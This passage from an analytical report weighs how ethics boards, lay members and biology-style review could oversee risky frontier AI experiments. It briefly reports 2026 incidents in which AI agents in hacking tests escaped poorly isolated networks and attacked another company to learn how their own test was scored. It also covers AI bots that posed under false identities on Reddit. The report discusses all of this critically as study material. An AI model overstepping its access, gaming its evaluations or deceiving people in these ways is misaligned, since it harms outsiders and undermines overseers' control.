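Inviting specialists takes time. The Tanzanian committees told Haule and colleagues that coordinating outside reviewers added to their workload and that work piled up when none were available. A board also has to notice that it needs help. Brian Jackson, a pathologist quoted in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, warns that IRB members may not know the right questions to ask about an AI tool whose workings they can't see. Although the Common Rule doesn't let an invited expert vote, Stark's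 observations suggest that a board may simply adopt the expert's view.

A simpler option is to let researchers explain their own work. *Researchers’ Experiences with IRB Oversight of Psychedelic Research* (2026) reports that scientists studying psychedelic drugs met some gaps and misunderstandings on their boards, supplied the missing information, and generally had good experiences. This is decent evidence that boards can handle unfamiliar subjects, but it comes from the people who were seeking approval. A board that learns about a subject only from the person who wants to run the experiment will have trouble spotting what that person has missed.

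A board can also specialize. The Health Research Authority identifies certain committees as having expertise in a type of study, such as research on children. Saginur (2008) describes the development of a specialized board in Ontario for cancer trials run at several hospitals. Members of such a board can compare each plan with others of its kind without having to learn the basics each time. But the organizers need a steady supply of similar studies and enough specialists to fill the seats. Those specialists may be friends or rivals of the people they review and may share the blind spots of their field.

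A central board, which may or may not specialize, reviews a study on behalf of many institutions. Everyone Klitzman interviewed preferred local review. One local board noticed that researchers planned to study young mothers' parenting skills at a private hospital, although the mothers who stood to gain most were poor and went to public clinics. A distant board might not have known which patients that hospital accepted. However, the interviewees all worked for local boards, so they had an obvious reason to defend them. They often argued that local boards reflect community values, but none gave Klitzman a clear example of values differing between communities.

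Central boards have become more common since those interviews. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded studies that involve several US institutions. Klitzman cites one study in which central boards saved time, staff effort and money, but the study didn't assess the quality of their reviews. His interviewees thought quality varied widely with who was on the board, and some worried about conflicts of interest at for-profit boards.

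Pooling reviews would probably help more in frontier AI than in medicine, because only a few companies run the most hazardous experiments and they can learn from one another's failures. Anthropic searched its old evaluation records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. A board that reviewed hacking tests at both companies could have asked for such a search earlier, if someone had told it about the first warning signs. But a central board's mistakes would affect every company that relies on it, and the board would know less than a company's own staff about how that company's networks work.

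Training is the least disruptive remedy, and probably the weakest. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* notes that a 2017 review of 106 ethics courses included no targeted training on AI in healthcare. Such training is fairly easy to add, but members don't always retain what they are taught. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge* (2026) tested committee members in Nepal before and after a course on research ethics. Afterwards, about a fifth still didn't fully understand their duty to protect participants' confidentiality, and scores fell on the question of whether even minimal-risk studies need approval.

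Reviewers have less to remember when they work from a list of questions. Reviewers at Veterans Affairs liked theirs, but those at the Kansas City hospital had used it on only four of seven AI studies, and Makridis and colleagues report no comparison with similar reviews done without it. Such a list can prompt a member to ask whether a test network is isolated, but someone still has to know enough to judge the answer.

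### Experts without ties to the companies

It is hard to find board members who understand frontier AI experiments and are independent of the companies that run them. Many of the people who understand these experiments best work at those companies, used to work there, or depend on them for funding. A former employee may still own shares. An academic may need a company's models or computing power for their next project, and a young researcher may be hoping for a job.

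Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who have the knowledge and none of these ties. Three people from two organizations carried out the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI decided whom to let in, so that number doesn't show how many others could have done the work.

Medicine has a milder version of the problem. In Klitzman's *Members of the Same Club* (2011), which draws on the same 46 interviews, IRB members described wanting to help the colleagues they reviewed, or competing with them. Some conflicts were indirectly financial, because a study would bring money to a colleague or the institution. The Common Rule bans conflicted reviewers, but members often decided for themselves whether to step aside, and some boards let conflicted members join the discussion or even vote. A university can replace a conflicted cardiologist with one from another city, but a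 frontier AI board might have few AI specialists left if it applied the rule strictly to everyone with a past or present tie to any of the companies.

One reply is that much of the necessary knowledge isn't about AI. A network engineer who had never trained a model could have checked whether Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet. Someone who had run safety reviews in aviation or nuclear power could have asked OpenAI who was allowed to restart its evaluations and what they had to know before doing so. Those were among the most important questions in the 2026 incidents, and far more people have these backgrounds than work as frontier AI researchers.

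This reply is largely right, and it makes the shortage less serious, because a board would need only a few AI specialists alongside the engineers. But security firms also sell their services to AI companies. Irregular, which built the evaluations for Anthropic, knew a great deal about security and still didn't notice the open connection. And a network engineer would probably not have guessed that agents stuck on impossible tasks would attack another company to learn how their own test was scored. An AI specialist might not have guessed it either, but would have been more likely to ask what the agents might do if they couldn't solve the task.

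Most of the agents in OpenAI's test ran on an unreleased prototype. Even an independent specialist would have known little about it, so a board would have had to learn about it from the people who wanted to run the test.

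## What do lay and unaffiliated members add?

Lay members mostly help make consent forms clearer, and there is little evidence that they change which studies go ahead. Unaffiliated members are there to question an institution's loyalty to its own researchers. That aim is sensible, but hardly anyone has measured how well they achieve it, partly because most studies of board members don't separate the two groups.

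A lay member isn't a specialist in the research under review, while an unaffiliated member has no tie to the institution doing it. Many people are unaffiliated but not lay. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes joining the IRB of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, as a community member "representing the public". Butcher had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had served on IRBs for 25 of them, and had once been based at Ochsner. He offered to serve after talking with his own doctor, who headed the board at the time. Someone with that background can advise a board on immunology but probably can't tell it how a consent form reads to a person who has never seen one.

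A hospital chaplain with no scientific training is a lay member but not an unaffiliated one, because the hospital pays their salary. The meaning of "nonscientist" is also unsettled. SACHRP's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist*, from a committee that advises the US health department, points out that two federal agencies explain the term differently, although their regulations use almost the same words.

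### American and British rules

The Common Rule requires one nonscientist and one unaffiliated member, who can be the same person. Britain used to require many more lay members. The Health Research Authority's *Governance arrangements for research ethics committees* (2021) required at least a third of each committee to be lay. On committees that reviewed drug trials, at least half of those lay members also had to have no background in health care, clinical research or running a health service.

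That changed on April 28, 2026, when *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* came into force. The *UK REC Policy document* (2026), which took effect the same day, doesn't specify what share of any committee's members must be lay.

| | US Common Rule | Britain until April 2026 | Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must attend | More than half the members, including a nonscientist | Seven members, including one lay and one expert | Five members, including the chair and one lay member |
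| Lay share | One nonscientist | At least a third | No fixed share |
| Ties to the institution | At least one member has none | The whole committee is independent of it | The whole committee is independent of it |

The Health Research Authority says in *Research ethics committees that review clinical trials* that the change is meant to stay in line with international standards, and that it doesn't expect existing committees to be affected. So far that seems right. Westmore (2026), in *People like you review health and social care research studies*, counts more than 280 lay members among just over 900, a little under a third, and they hold about a third of the chair and vice-chair posts. But a committee can now lawfully decide on a drug trial with one lay person and four professionals present.

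The difference in members' ties to the institution matters more. An American IRB usually belongs to the institution whose research it reviews, so most members are colleagues and the unaffiliated member is an exception. In Britain an outside authority appoints all the members, who declare an interest if a study comes too close to their own work.

Who counts as "lay" also depends on the field. British law now defines a lay member as someone with no formal qualification or professional experience in clinical research or health care. The examples in the Health Research Authority's *REC member roles and designations* include lawyers, academic ethicists, vets and people with science degrees. A machine-learning engineer who had never worked in health could therefore serve as a lay member of a medical committee, and a cardiologist might count as lay on an AI board.

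### How boards find these members

American boards mostly find lay and unaffiliated members by word of mouth, according to Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), which draws on the same 46 interviews as his work on local boards. The interviewees usually called them "community members" and often weren't sure who should fill the role. One board had a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired research director. Another community member had no formal tie to the institution, but she had previously run the IRB's office and now managed the office of a company whose studies that IRB reviewed.

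These accounts come mainly from people who run boards. Klitzman interviewed 39 chairs, directors and administrators but only seven other members, one of whom was a nonscientist.

Britain recruits more openly. The Health Research Authority's *Managing REC members recruitment and appointment policy* (2026) describes an online application, an informal discussion that includes a simple ethics review, and an identity check. The work is unpaid, and about a fifth of members leave each year. Open recruitment still hasn't produced a cross-section of the public. In a Health Research Authority survey, only about 1% of members were under 30.

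### What they do in meetings

*The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), by Lidz and colleagues, is the closest study of what community members do in board meetings. The researchers taped 17 meetings at large medical research centers and interviewed 15 community members, meaning unaffiliated ones, and 152 other members and staff. Boards rarely made a community member the primary reviewer, who reads a study most closely and leads the discussion. Community members were more active when they had no assigned role, and they concentrated on consent and confidentiality.

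That matters because primary reviewers and chairs do most of the talking. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) found this in *The Silent Majority*, a study of meetings at eight of the 25 American academic medical centers with the most NIH funding. They suggest that smaller boards might work equally well. But a member who says nothing about nine sensible studies could still object to a tenth, and counting contributions doesn't show what a board would have decided without that person.

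People may speak more when the others recognize their expertise. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* analyzed 49 meetings of panels that advise the Food and Drug Administration. These panels aren't ethics boards, but their members come from different professions. After adjusting for other factors, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians, while other members who weren't physicians spoke 213 fewer. Having a recognized specialty probably helped biostatisticians take a large part without a medical degree.

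Lay members often report feeling out of place. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 nonscientist and unaffiliated members from 11 IRBs. Of these, 88% had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by their board's scientists, and 78% wanted more education. Klitzman found that most community members got little or no orientation, and one new member was told, "Just do what everyone else is doing."

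Experience and training may also make lay members think more like insiders. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* quotes a former member named Slaven, who gradually learned the jargon, came to identify with the professionals and asked fewer basic questions. She wondered whether she had lost the perspective she was there to provide.

### Do the usual reasons hold up?

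Supporters usually argue that lay and unaffiliated members make consent forms more readable, give those at risk a voice, act as a check on professional loyalty, and build public trust.

The consent-form argument has the best support. One chair told Klitzman that doctors on the board couldn't read a form as a layperson would, because they knew what all the words meant. That board postponed studies when the form wasn't clear. But the chair was worried about participants with a sixth-grade education, and 72% of the members in Sengupta and Lo's survey had advanced degrees. The benefit would also apply to only some AI research. It would help with the chatbot trial for insomnia, which needs a good consent form, but not with a hacking test on a sealed network, which has no participants.

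It is less clear that these members represent the people at risk. American law comes closest to requiring such representation in its rules on prison research. eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved* requires at least one member who is a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and a majority with no association with the prison. Under Britain's 2021 rules, by contrast, members could come from interest groups but did not represent them. Anderson spoke to 16 unaffiliated nonscientists and found them unsure whom they represented.

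In OpenAI's failed test, the people at risk were the owners of machines that the agents might reach. Someone who runs a small hospital's servers might represent them well, and would be unaffiliated but not quite a layperson. If an experiment endangers the general public, an ordinary resident has as good a claim as anyone to a seat on the review body.

The loyalty argument supports unaffiliated members whether or not they are experts, because it is about ties to the organization, and even a lay employee could lose their job. There is little evidence on whether unaffiliated members are tougher, and some of it is discouraging. Klitzman cites a comparison by Rothstein and Phuong in which unaffiliated members were less likely than the doctors and nurses on boards to rate oversight after approval as very important. An AI board would need members who care about this oversight, since OpenAI's failures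 happened while its test was running.

Westmore argues that people take part in research when they trust it, and that lay members of review boards help to build that trust. This is plausible, but a lay member can't do much to reassure people who have never heard of the board. Luthardt, Evans and colleagues, in *Community Day at the IRB*, call the boards "largely mysterious to people in many communities". Their university, Johns Hopkins, began inviting Baltimore residents to spend half a day with its IRB.

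### How Cambridge residents judged recombinant DNA

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a better test of the trust argument. In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists publicly disagreed about whether an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. The City Council held hearings on June 23, the day the NIH released its national safety guidelines, and on July 7. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, those requiring P3 or P4 containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* adds that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

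The council also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a board of scientists, but the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. So he approached residents from different walks of life.

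The letter names eight people, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a public health nurse and two doctors, one certified in infectious diseases. Cambridge Day says that nobody on the board had experience in biology research. In that sense they were lay members, but several knew a good deal about disease and hospitals, and Sullivan had picked the members himself.

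He asked them mainly whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants with his approval, ask for laboratory plans and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. That is about 35 meetings on a single issue, whereas a British research ethics committee holds ten full meetings a year for all its studies.

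The members agreed to recommend that the research go ahead under safety rules adapted from the NIH guidelines. *DNA, Eventually* (Dalton) describes the January 1977 council meeting where they presented this recommendation. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but the extension was 30 days. *City Council Approves DNA Research* (Dalton) reports that the council ratified the proposals on February 7. The city also set up a standing Biohazards Committee to oversee the work, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that three former board members advised it that December.

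This is probably the best case for lay review. A narrowly divided council got a united answer from residents and made it law within about a month. It is weaker evidence on whether residents can spot a danger. The feared epidemics never came, so a board that had approved everything without reading it would have looked just as good. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favored the research had both the more polished argument and the better data. Nobody knows what the residents would have done if the side with the more polished argument had had the worse data.

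### Could a board for AI experiments do the same?

The Cambridge board had plenty of time, heard experts disagree, had a single question to answer, and reported to a council ready to act on its answer. The single question would be the easiest of these conditions to reproduce. A panel of residents could consider whether a company may run hacking tests with the usual safeguards off if the test network has any route to the internet. This question is no harder to understand than the one about P3 laboratories, although the panel might have to revisit its answer as models improve.

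The time lay review takes is a bigger problem. The moratorium blocked the higher-risk experiments while the Cambridge residents were still learning about them. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after opening a security incident, which is too little time for a panel to hold 35 meetings. Review with lay members can be quick, though. RQA (2026), an association for research quality professionals, reports a five-day ethics review of an Ebola vaccine trial in Britain, where the law requires a lay member at such meetings. But members of that kind of committee apply rules they already know, while the Cambridge board had to decide what the rules should be. A lay panel could spend months setting conditions for a whole class of AI experiments and leave specialists to apply them to each run.

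A board would also find it hard to recruit experts to argue the other side. George Wald, a Harvard biology professor, publicly opposed recombinant DNA research that his own university wanted to do. AI researchers disagree in public about risk too, but only a company's own staff are likely to know much about an unreleased prototype, and they may not want to argue against their employer. The board could instead give an outside evaluator access to the model and ask for the best case against the experiment. METR's investigators got some such access at OpenAI, but only after the damage was done.

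Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to lay membership than they seem. Members of British committees must keep applications confidential. Observers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the organizers can turn them away if the research is commercially sensitive. A lay member can therefore read a secret plan. But confidentiality weakens the public-trust argument for including lay members, because other people can't hear what the experts told the board. In Cambridge, by contrast, curious residents could attend, and they packed City Hall.

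Requiring security clearances would narrow the choice of lay members further. Britain sends military studies to a separate Ministry of Defence committee with compatible standards, and an AI board might need a similar arrangement for tests that involve classified information. A lay person can get a clearance, but a board in a hurry would be tempted to pick people who already have one, and many of them will have worked for the government or its contractors.

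The city council is the part of the Cambridge arrangement that an AI company would find hardest to imitate. The Cambridge board formally only advised the city's health commissioner, but it mattered because the moratorium was in force and elected officials were waiting for its report. An AI company could promise to pause research until a panel had reported, but it could change its mind unless someone else could enforce the promise.

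### The case against lay seats

The case against lay seats is strong for a board that reviews individual AI experiments. The worst flaws in a test plan are often technical. Members who can't follow the discussion will probably defer to those who can, and then the board decides as it would have without them. Their presence may also do some harm if the public believes that an independent person has checked the plan when that person only sat through the meeting. On a five-member board, giving a seat to a resident also leaves one fewer for specialists such as network engineers. Lay members may also be swayed by a polished argument, and a rich company can usually afford the more polished one.

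For reading test plans, unaffiliated experts look like a better choice than lay members. Defenders of lay members can argue that they ask simple questions that specialists forget, such as who will be watching the test on Saturday night, and Slaven did ask more of the "whys and hows" when she was new. But an unaffiliated safety engineer could ask the same questions and also judge the answers, and only a few of Klitzman's interviewees described cases in which a community member's input had been very important.

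Lay members have a better claim when the question is how much risk strangers should bear. A specialist may be able to estimate the chance that a test will damage somebody else's servers. That estimate doesn't settle whether the knowledge is worth the risk, and a specialist who wants the knowledge isn't an obvious person to decide. The Cambridge residents had to make this kind of judgment, and they could make it once for many experiments.

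A board with lay members can check whether the others listen to them. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* recommends reviewing minutes or recordings for voices missing from the debate, and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. Since primary reviewers are the ones who get to talk, a board could also give lay members that role more often, as one of Klitzman's boards sometimes did.

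## What happened when ethics boards were extended to the social sciences?

Ethics boards delayed a lot of harmless social research, while some studies that deceived or manipulated people went ahead without any board that could stop them. Whether a study needed approval depended first on who funded it and where the researchers worked, and only then on how dangerous it was.

### How interviews came under medical rules

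In 1966, the year the US Public Health Service made prior review a condition of its grants, the sociologist Gresham Sykes reported fears among social scientists that committees would be overzealous, would cover too many fields to judge any of them well, or would become rubber stamps. Schrag (2011), in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, finds that later complaints have been largely the same.

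The first policy dealt with clinical research, but the Public Health Service soon extended it to the behavioral and social research it funded. The national commission of 1974 dealt with "biomedical and behavioral research", but Schrag points out in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* that neither the commission nor the act that created it defined "behavioral research". The anthropologist Ellen Marakowitz notes in *Regulated Research*, her review of Schrag's history for the American Association of University Professors, that the commission had no representatives from the social sciences, yet its work led to rules that covered surveys, fieldwork and "even conversations".

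In 1979 the health department proposed regulations that would have covered most social science research. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, campaigned for broad exemptions for research that normally carries little or no risk, and hundreds of other scholars protested too. They won much of what they wanted. The 1981 regulations mostly exempted surveys and interviews unless researchers recorded who the participants were and the answers could get those participants into legal or financial trouble. The regulations also let researchers interview public officials freely.

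The exemptions then became much less effective. Universities began to require review even of unfunded projects, which Marakowitz calls one of the most protested changes. There was a series of medical scandals in the late 1990s, and in 1999 federal officials suspended federally funded research at Duke University Medical Center for four days, mostly because of problems with its IRB. Schrag writes that such enforcement led universities to tighten controls on every discipline. Officials also discouraged researchers from deciding for themselves that their work was exempt, so a historian might have to apply to the board to confirm that hers was. Political scientists complained that the distinction between risky and low-risk research was disappearing, according to *Protecting Human Research Participants, IRBs, and Political Science Redux*.

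The 2018 Common Rule relaxed some requirements. It no longer counts oral history, biography or journalism as research when the work is about the particular people it describes. It exempts some brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance, and it ended yearly review for most low-risk studies. Social Science Space's *Common Rule Reform* (2017) still called the revision "a botched job", and Schrag objects that it leaves "behavioral research" undefined. The changes also helped some researchers more than others. The rule no longer covers someone who records a veteran's life story, but it still covers a sociologist who interviews 40 veterans to learn why some become homeless, even if the project turns out to be exempt.

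### Schrag's six complaints

Schrag had been collecting complaints about ethics boards on a blog since December 2006. His 2011 essay sorts them into six claims, each with examples:

1. *Boards impose silly restrictions.* Irena Grugulis wanted to watch how people learned skills at a computer games company. Her committee asked for written consent from about 250 workers, every delivery person, and the waitress who brought the pizzas. It backed down after a long correspondence.
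2. *Review is a solution in search of a problem.* Stuart Plattner was responsible for human-subjects issues at the National Science Foundation, a US funding agency, from 1993 to 2006. He never learned of a case in which anthropological research had actually harmed a respondent.
3. *Boards lack expertise.* Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers about the causes of terrorism. The chair of the board that blocked him was an expert on how window tinting and defoggers affect drivers.
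4. *Boards apply the wrong principles.* Public health researchers wanted to buy single cigarettes to find out which shops were selling them illegally. Their board wouldn't let them.
5. *Review harms the innocent.* Well-off families gave a researcher their time to talk about their children's education. Her university then barred her from using the interviews.
6. *Better options exist.* The University of Pennsylvania lets some researchers leave out the details of a changing research plan if they have had ethics training suited to their own discipline.

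A critic gathered these stories, so we can't tell from them how often boards behave this way. Schrag also cites a survey of ethnographers, in which only 8% thought the changes their boards proposed would protect the people they studied, and 32% thought the changes would be bad for those people. The ethnographers had a grievance, but they also knew the people they studied better than the boards did.

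The second claim matters most, because if social research almost never hurts anyone, it makes little difference how well boards review it. Plattner's testimony is weaker than it looks, because boards were already reviewing research throughout those years and people harmed by a study would rarely think to tell the National Science Foundation. Schrag answers that nobody has shown systematic abuse in social science before review began either. He compares crediting the boards with preventing harm to crediting a magic rock with preventing tiger attacks in an American town.

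The board with the window-tinting expert raised a reasonable objection to Atran's interviews when it doubted that prisoners could freely consent. It also worried that the interviews might lead to the arrest of terrorists who were still at large. This second objection supports Schrag's fourth claim more than his third, because the board was treating the arrest of a would-be bomber as a harm to avoid, as if he were a patient in a drug trial.

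### The case for review

Social research has hurt people, or put them in serious danger. For *Tearoom Trade* (1970), Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public bathrooms and used their license plates to identify them, at a time when they could have lost their jobs if exposed. Sudhir Venkatesh studied the underground earnings of people in a Chicago housing project. He shared some of his notes with two powerful residents, who used them to extort more money from their neighbors. Nancy Scheper-Hughes's book about an Irish village hinted at incestuous feelings between adult brothers and sisters who lived together. The villagers were still angry when she returned about 20 years later.

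A board could have helped with some of this. It would probably have objected to the license plates, and if it had asked Venkatesh who else would see his notes, it might have saved his neighbors some money. It could have done little for the Irish villagers, because the offending passages hadn't been written when the fieldwork began. Schrag suggests that an outside reader check such work before publication. Wittmayer (2026) raises a similar concern about research done together with communities, where many ethical problems arise only after a committee has approved the project, but still thinks prior approval matters for protecting participants.

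Marakowitz, who sits on Columbia University's IRB, agrees that the risk in most social research is minimal. But several of her students who at first opposed review later told her that it had made them think harder about risks to the people they studied. She also faults Schrag for leaving out certificates of confidentiality, which boards can require to help protect sensitive data from a subpoena. These benefits are modest, and a good supervisor could get students to think harder about risks without a board.

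Review also leaves a record of what the researcher promised. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins told his committee that his survey of deaths in Iraq wouldn't collect people's names, but the forms had a space for them. Because he had submitted a plan, the university could hold him to it, and it suspended his right to lead research on people. Schrag accepts this as a success for review, though he can't think of a similar case outside health research.

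All this is a fair case for checking studies that collect damaging facts about identifiable people, but it doesn't justify asking a waitress to sign a consent form.

Rebecca Tapscott (2025) doubts that reform can fix the mismatch. *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* argues that medicine has a shared idea of what counts as benefit and harm, while social scientists disagree about it and question it as part of their job, so a board can't objectively weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Tapscott examines the arguments over four real controversies and concludes that a board's verdict reflects the views of its members and their institution. Review may still be desirable, in her view, but its approval shouldn't count as proof that a study is ethical. *Encountering Your IRB 2.0* had already called for a "reset" of research ethics in the social sciences instead of more tinkering.

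Tapscott's argument is convincing for research that sets out to expose somebody. Schrag describes a sociologist who watched managers at a Ford factory make people keep working beside a colleague's corpse. Publishing this might harm Ford, and people will disagree about whether that harm counts against the research or is its purpose. The argument is less convincing for Venkatesh's notes, since hardly anyone would defend the extortion.

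Risky AI experiments raise questions about both harm and the value of the knowledge gained. People can agree that wrecking a stranger's server is harmful, but they disagree much more about whether it is good to learn how to make AI systems more capable.

### Facebook's experiment on moods

To find out whether moods spread online, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012. Software classified posts by whether they contained positive or negative words. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, another saw fewer of the negative ones, and comparison groups had posts hidden at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

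The results appeared in a scientific journal in June 2014. Two of the three authors were at Cornell University at the time of the study, but Cornell's IRB had concluded that it didn't need to review the work. The university's stated reason, reprinted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, was that Facebook had run the study independently and the Cornell professor, Jeffrey Hancock, had seen only the results. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* adds that Facebook had run the experiment before anyone consulted the IRB.

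However, the paper credits both Cornell researchers with helping design the study. A university spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that their early role was limited to initial discussions and collaboration with Facebook. If those discussions shaped the design, Cornell could have asked for the plan before Facebook changed anyone's feed.

As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the Common Rule. According to the paper, users had consented by accepting the company's data use policy when they joined. In Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor accepted that Facebook was exempt, but worried that it might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out. EPIC, a privacy organization, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Facebook later admitted that it had gone about the study the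 wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

The average effect was tiny, and a board might well have approved the experiment. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people is little evidence of how the experiment affected the few who were already severely depressed. A board could have asked Facebook to leave out anyone who had recently posted about suicide, with almost no loss to the study.

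### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the Reddit case, an ethics committee saw the plan in advance and gave sensible advice, and the researchers didn't follow it.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people invite others to change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes comments on 1,061 posts. For some posts, the researchers gave the AI models only the post itself. For others, they added another model's guesses at the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the person's earlier posts. For a third set, they used a model trained on past comments that had changed people's minds.

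Writers on the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The personalized comments earned one 18% of the time, the unpersonalized ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared.

The bots used false identities, with separate accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience for the writer. The researchers who ran the bots also falsely told their profiling model that the users had given informed consent, according to a prompt quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted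 Secret AI Experiment*.

The university's account is more complicated than the summary's statement that its ethics committee approved the study. The committee considered the project in April 2024 as one of four projects and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with Reddit's rules. But the committee's opinions aren't legally binding, and the researchers later admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments.

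The university also told Swissinfo that it wasn't responsible for the experiment because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started it only afterwards. But the forum's moderators reported that the committee had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the university has never publicly named the researchers.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review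 such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

A binding review might have prevented this. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have foreseen that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist. But a moderator told Retraction Watch that Reddit forbids misleading impersonation, so a binding order to follow Reddit's rules would have ruled out the false identities even if nobody on the committee had imagined them.

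A board could also have asked for a safer design. OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the same forum to test how persuasive its models were, without posting anything. The Zurich researchers thought that artificial tests miss how people behave in real arguments. That is a scientific limitation, but a board that can refuse a study is entitled to decide that the knowledge isn't worth deceiving people who are discussing rape.

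### What "AI research" would catch and miss

| Study | What could go wrong | What the board did or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Grugulis at the games company | Some embarrassment for a few workers | Held up the study over consent forms |
| Atran's interviews with failed bombers | Pressure on prisoners, legal trouble for them or others | Blocked the interviews |
| Facebook's experiment on moods | Worse moods for some of 689,003 users | Nothing, because Cornell's board decided the work was outside its remit |
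| The Reddit experiment | Deception about traumatic subjects, and loss of trust in the forum | Gave advice that the researchers could ignore |

These cases are known because somebody complained, so they can't show how common either mistake is. Once a study was in the system, low risk could get it an exemption or a quicker review. Risk had much less influence on who had to enter the system. Even at universities, many researchers may not have asked for review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of papers using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar.

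A board for "AI research" would probably repeat both mistakes. Taken literally, its remit would cover a student who trains a small model to recognize birdsong, as well as Jaidka and Ahmed, who only analyzed comments that bots had already posted. But a company could avoid review of a hazardous training run by calling it product development, and a researcher could avoid review by leaving a university and running the experiment independently.

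The board's remit would be better defined by what makes the work dangerous to outsiders, regardless of who funds it or what they call it. For example, a team might have to go to the board before switching off a capable model's safeguards against hacking, giving AI agents a route to other people's computers, or testing a model on people who don't know about the test. This duty should stay with the project if the lead researcher changes jobs.

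Somebody has to decide whether a project meets these conditions, and the researchers have a reason to say it doesn't. Universities dealt with this problem by making nearly everyone ask the board, so harmless work ended up there again. Schrag describes a more promising idea from Lisa Rasmussen, in which scholarly organizations write templates for low-risk research and anyone who follows one is automatically exempt. An AI template might cover small models on a computer with no network connection. The board could check a random sample of these projects to discourage false claims, and it would have to revise the templates as small models became more capable.

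Templates would still miss a project that becomes dangerous after it starts. Martin Tolich and Maureen Fitzgerald, whom Schrag also cites, want boards to ask researchers what happens if a project changes after approval. An AI board could settle this in advance by requiring review as soon as a project's agents reach a system they weren't supposed to. That rule would have applied at OpenAI in May 2026, during routine training.

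## How does biology review experiments that could endanger the public?

In the United States, committees at researchers' own institutions review most hazardous biology, and federal bodies examine the riskiest projects before the government funds them. The local committees can refuse a study, but the federal bodies have mostly given advice. They may also have missed some dangerous projects because funding agencies chose which ones to send them. In July 2026 the government adopted a much stricter policy built around a single national review body, but there is no public sign yet that the body exists.

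Biology is a closer precedent for risky AI experiments than medical research is, because its experiments can harm people who never agreed to take part. Volunteers in a drug trial sign a consent form, but anyone could catch an altered flu virus from a laboratory worker on a bus. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that "the public" in this debate means everyone who could fall ill or die if a pathogen got out. Biology's reviewers also consider what other people might do with a published result, which IRBs are supposed to leave out under the Common Rule.

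Most of the recent argument is about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, some of which may make it more dangerous. Supporters think it shows which mutations to watch for and helps with vaccines. Critics reply that researchers could learn much the same things with safer methods, and that one accident could start a pandemic.

### The committee for recombinant DNA

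NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974, after leading scientists called for a voluntary pause on some of these experiments. The committee drafted the safety guidelines that the Cambridge residents' board later adapted. Its first members were nearly all scientists. At the end of 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, enlarged it from 11 members to 25 and gave about a third of the seats to people who knew about subjects such as law, public health and the environment.

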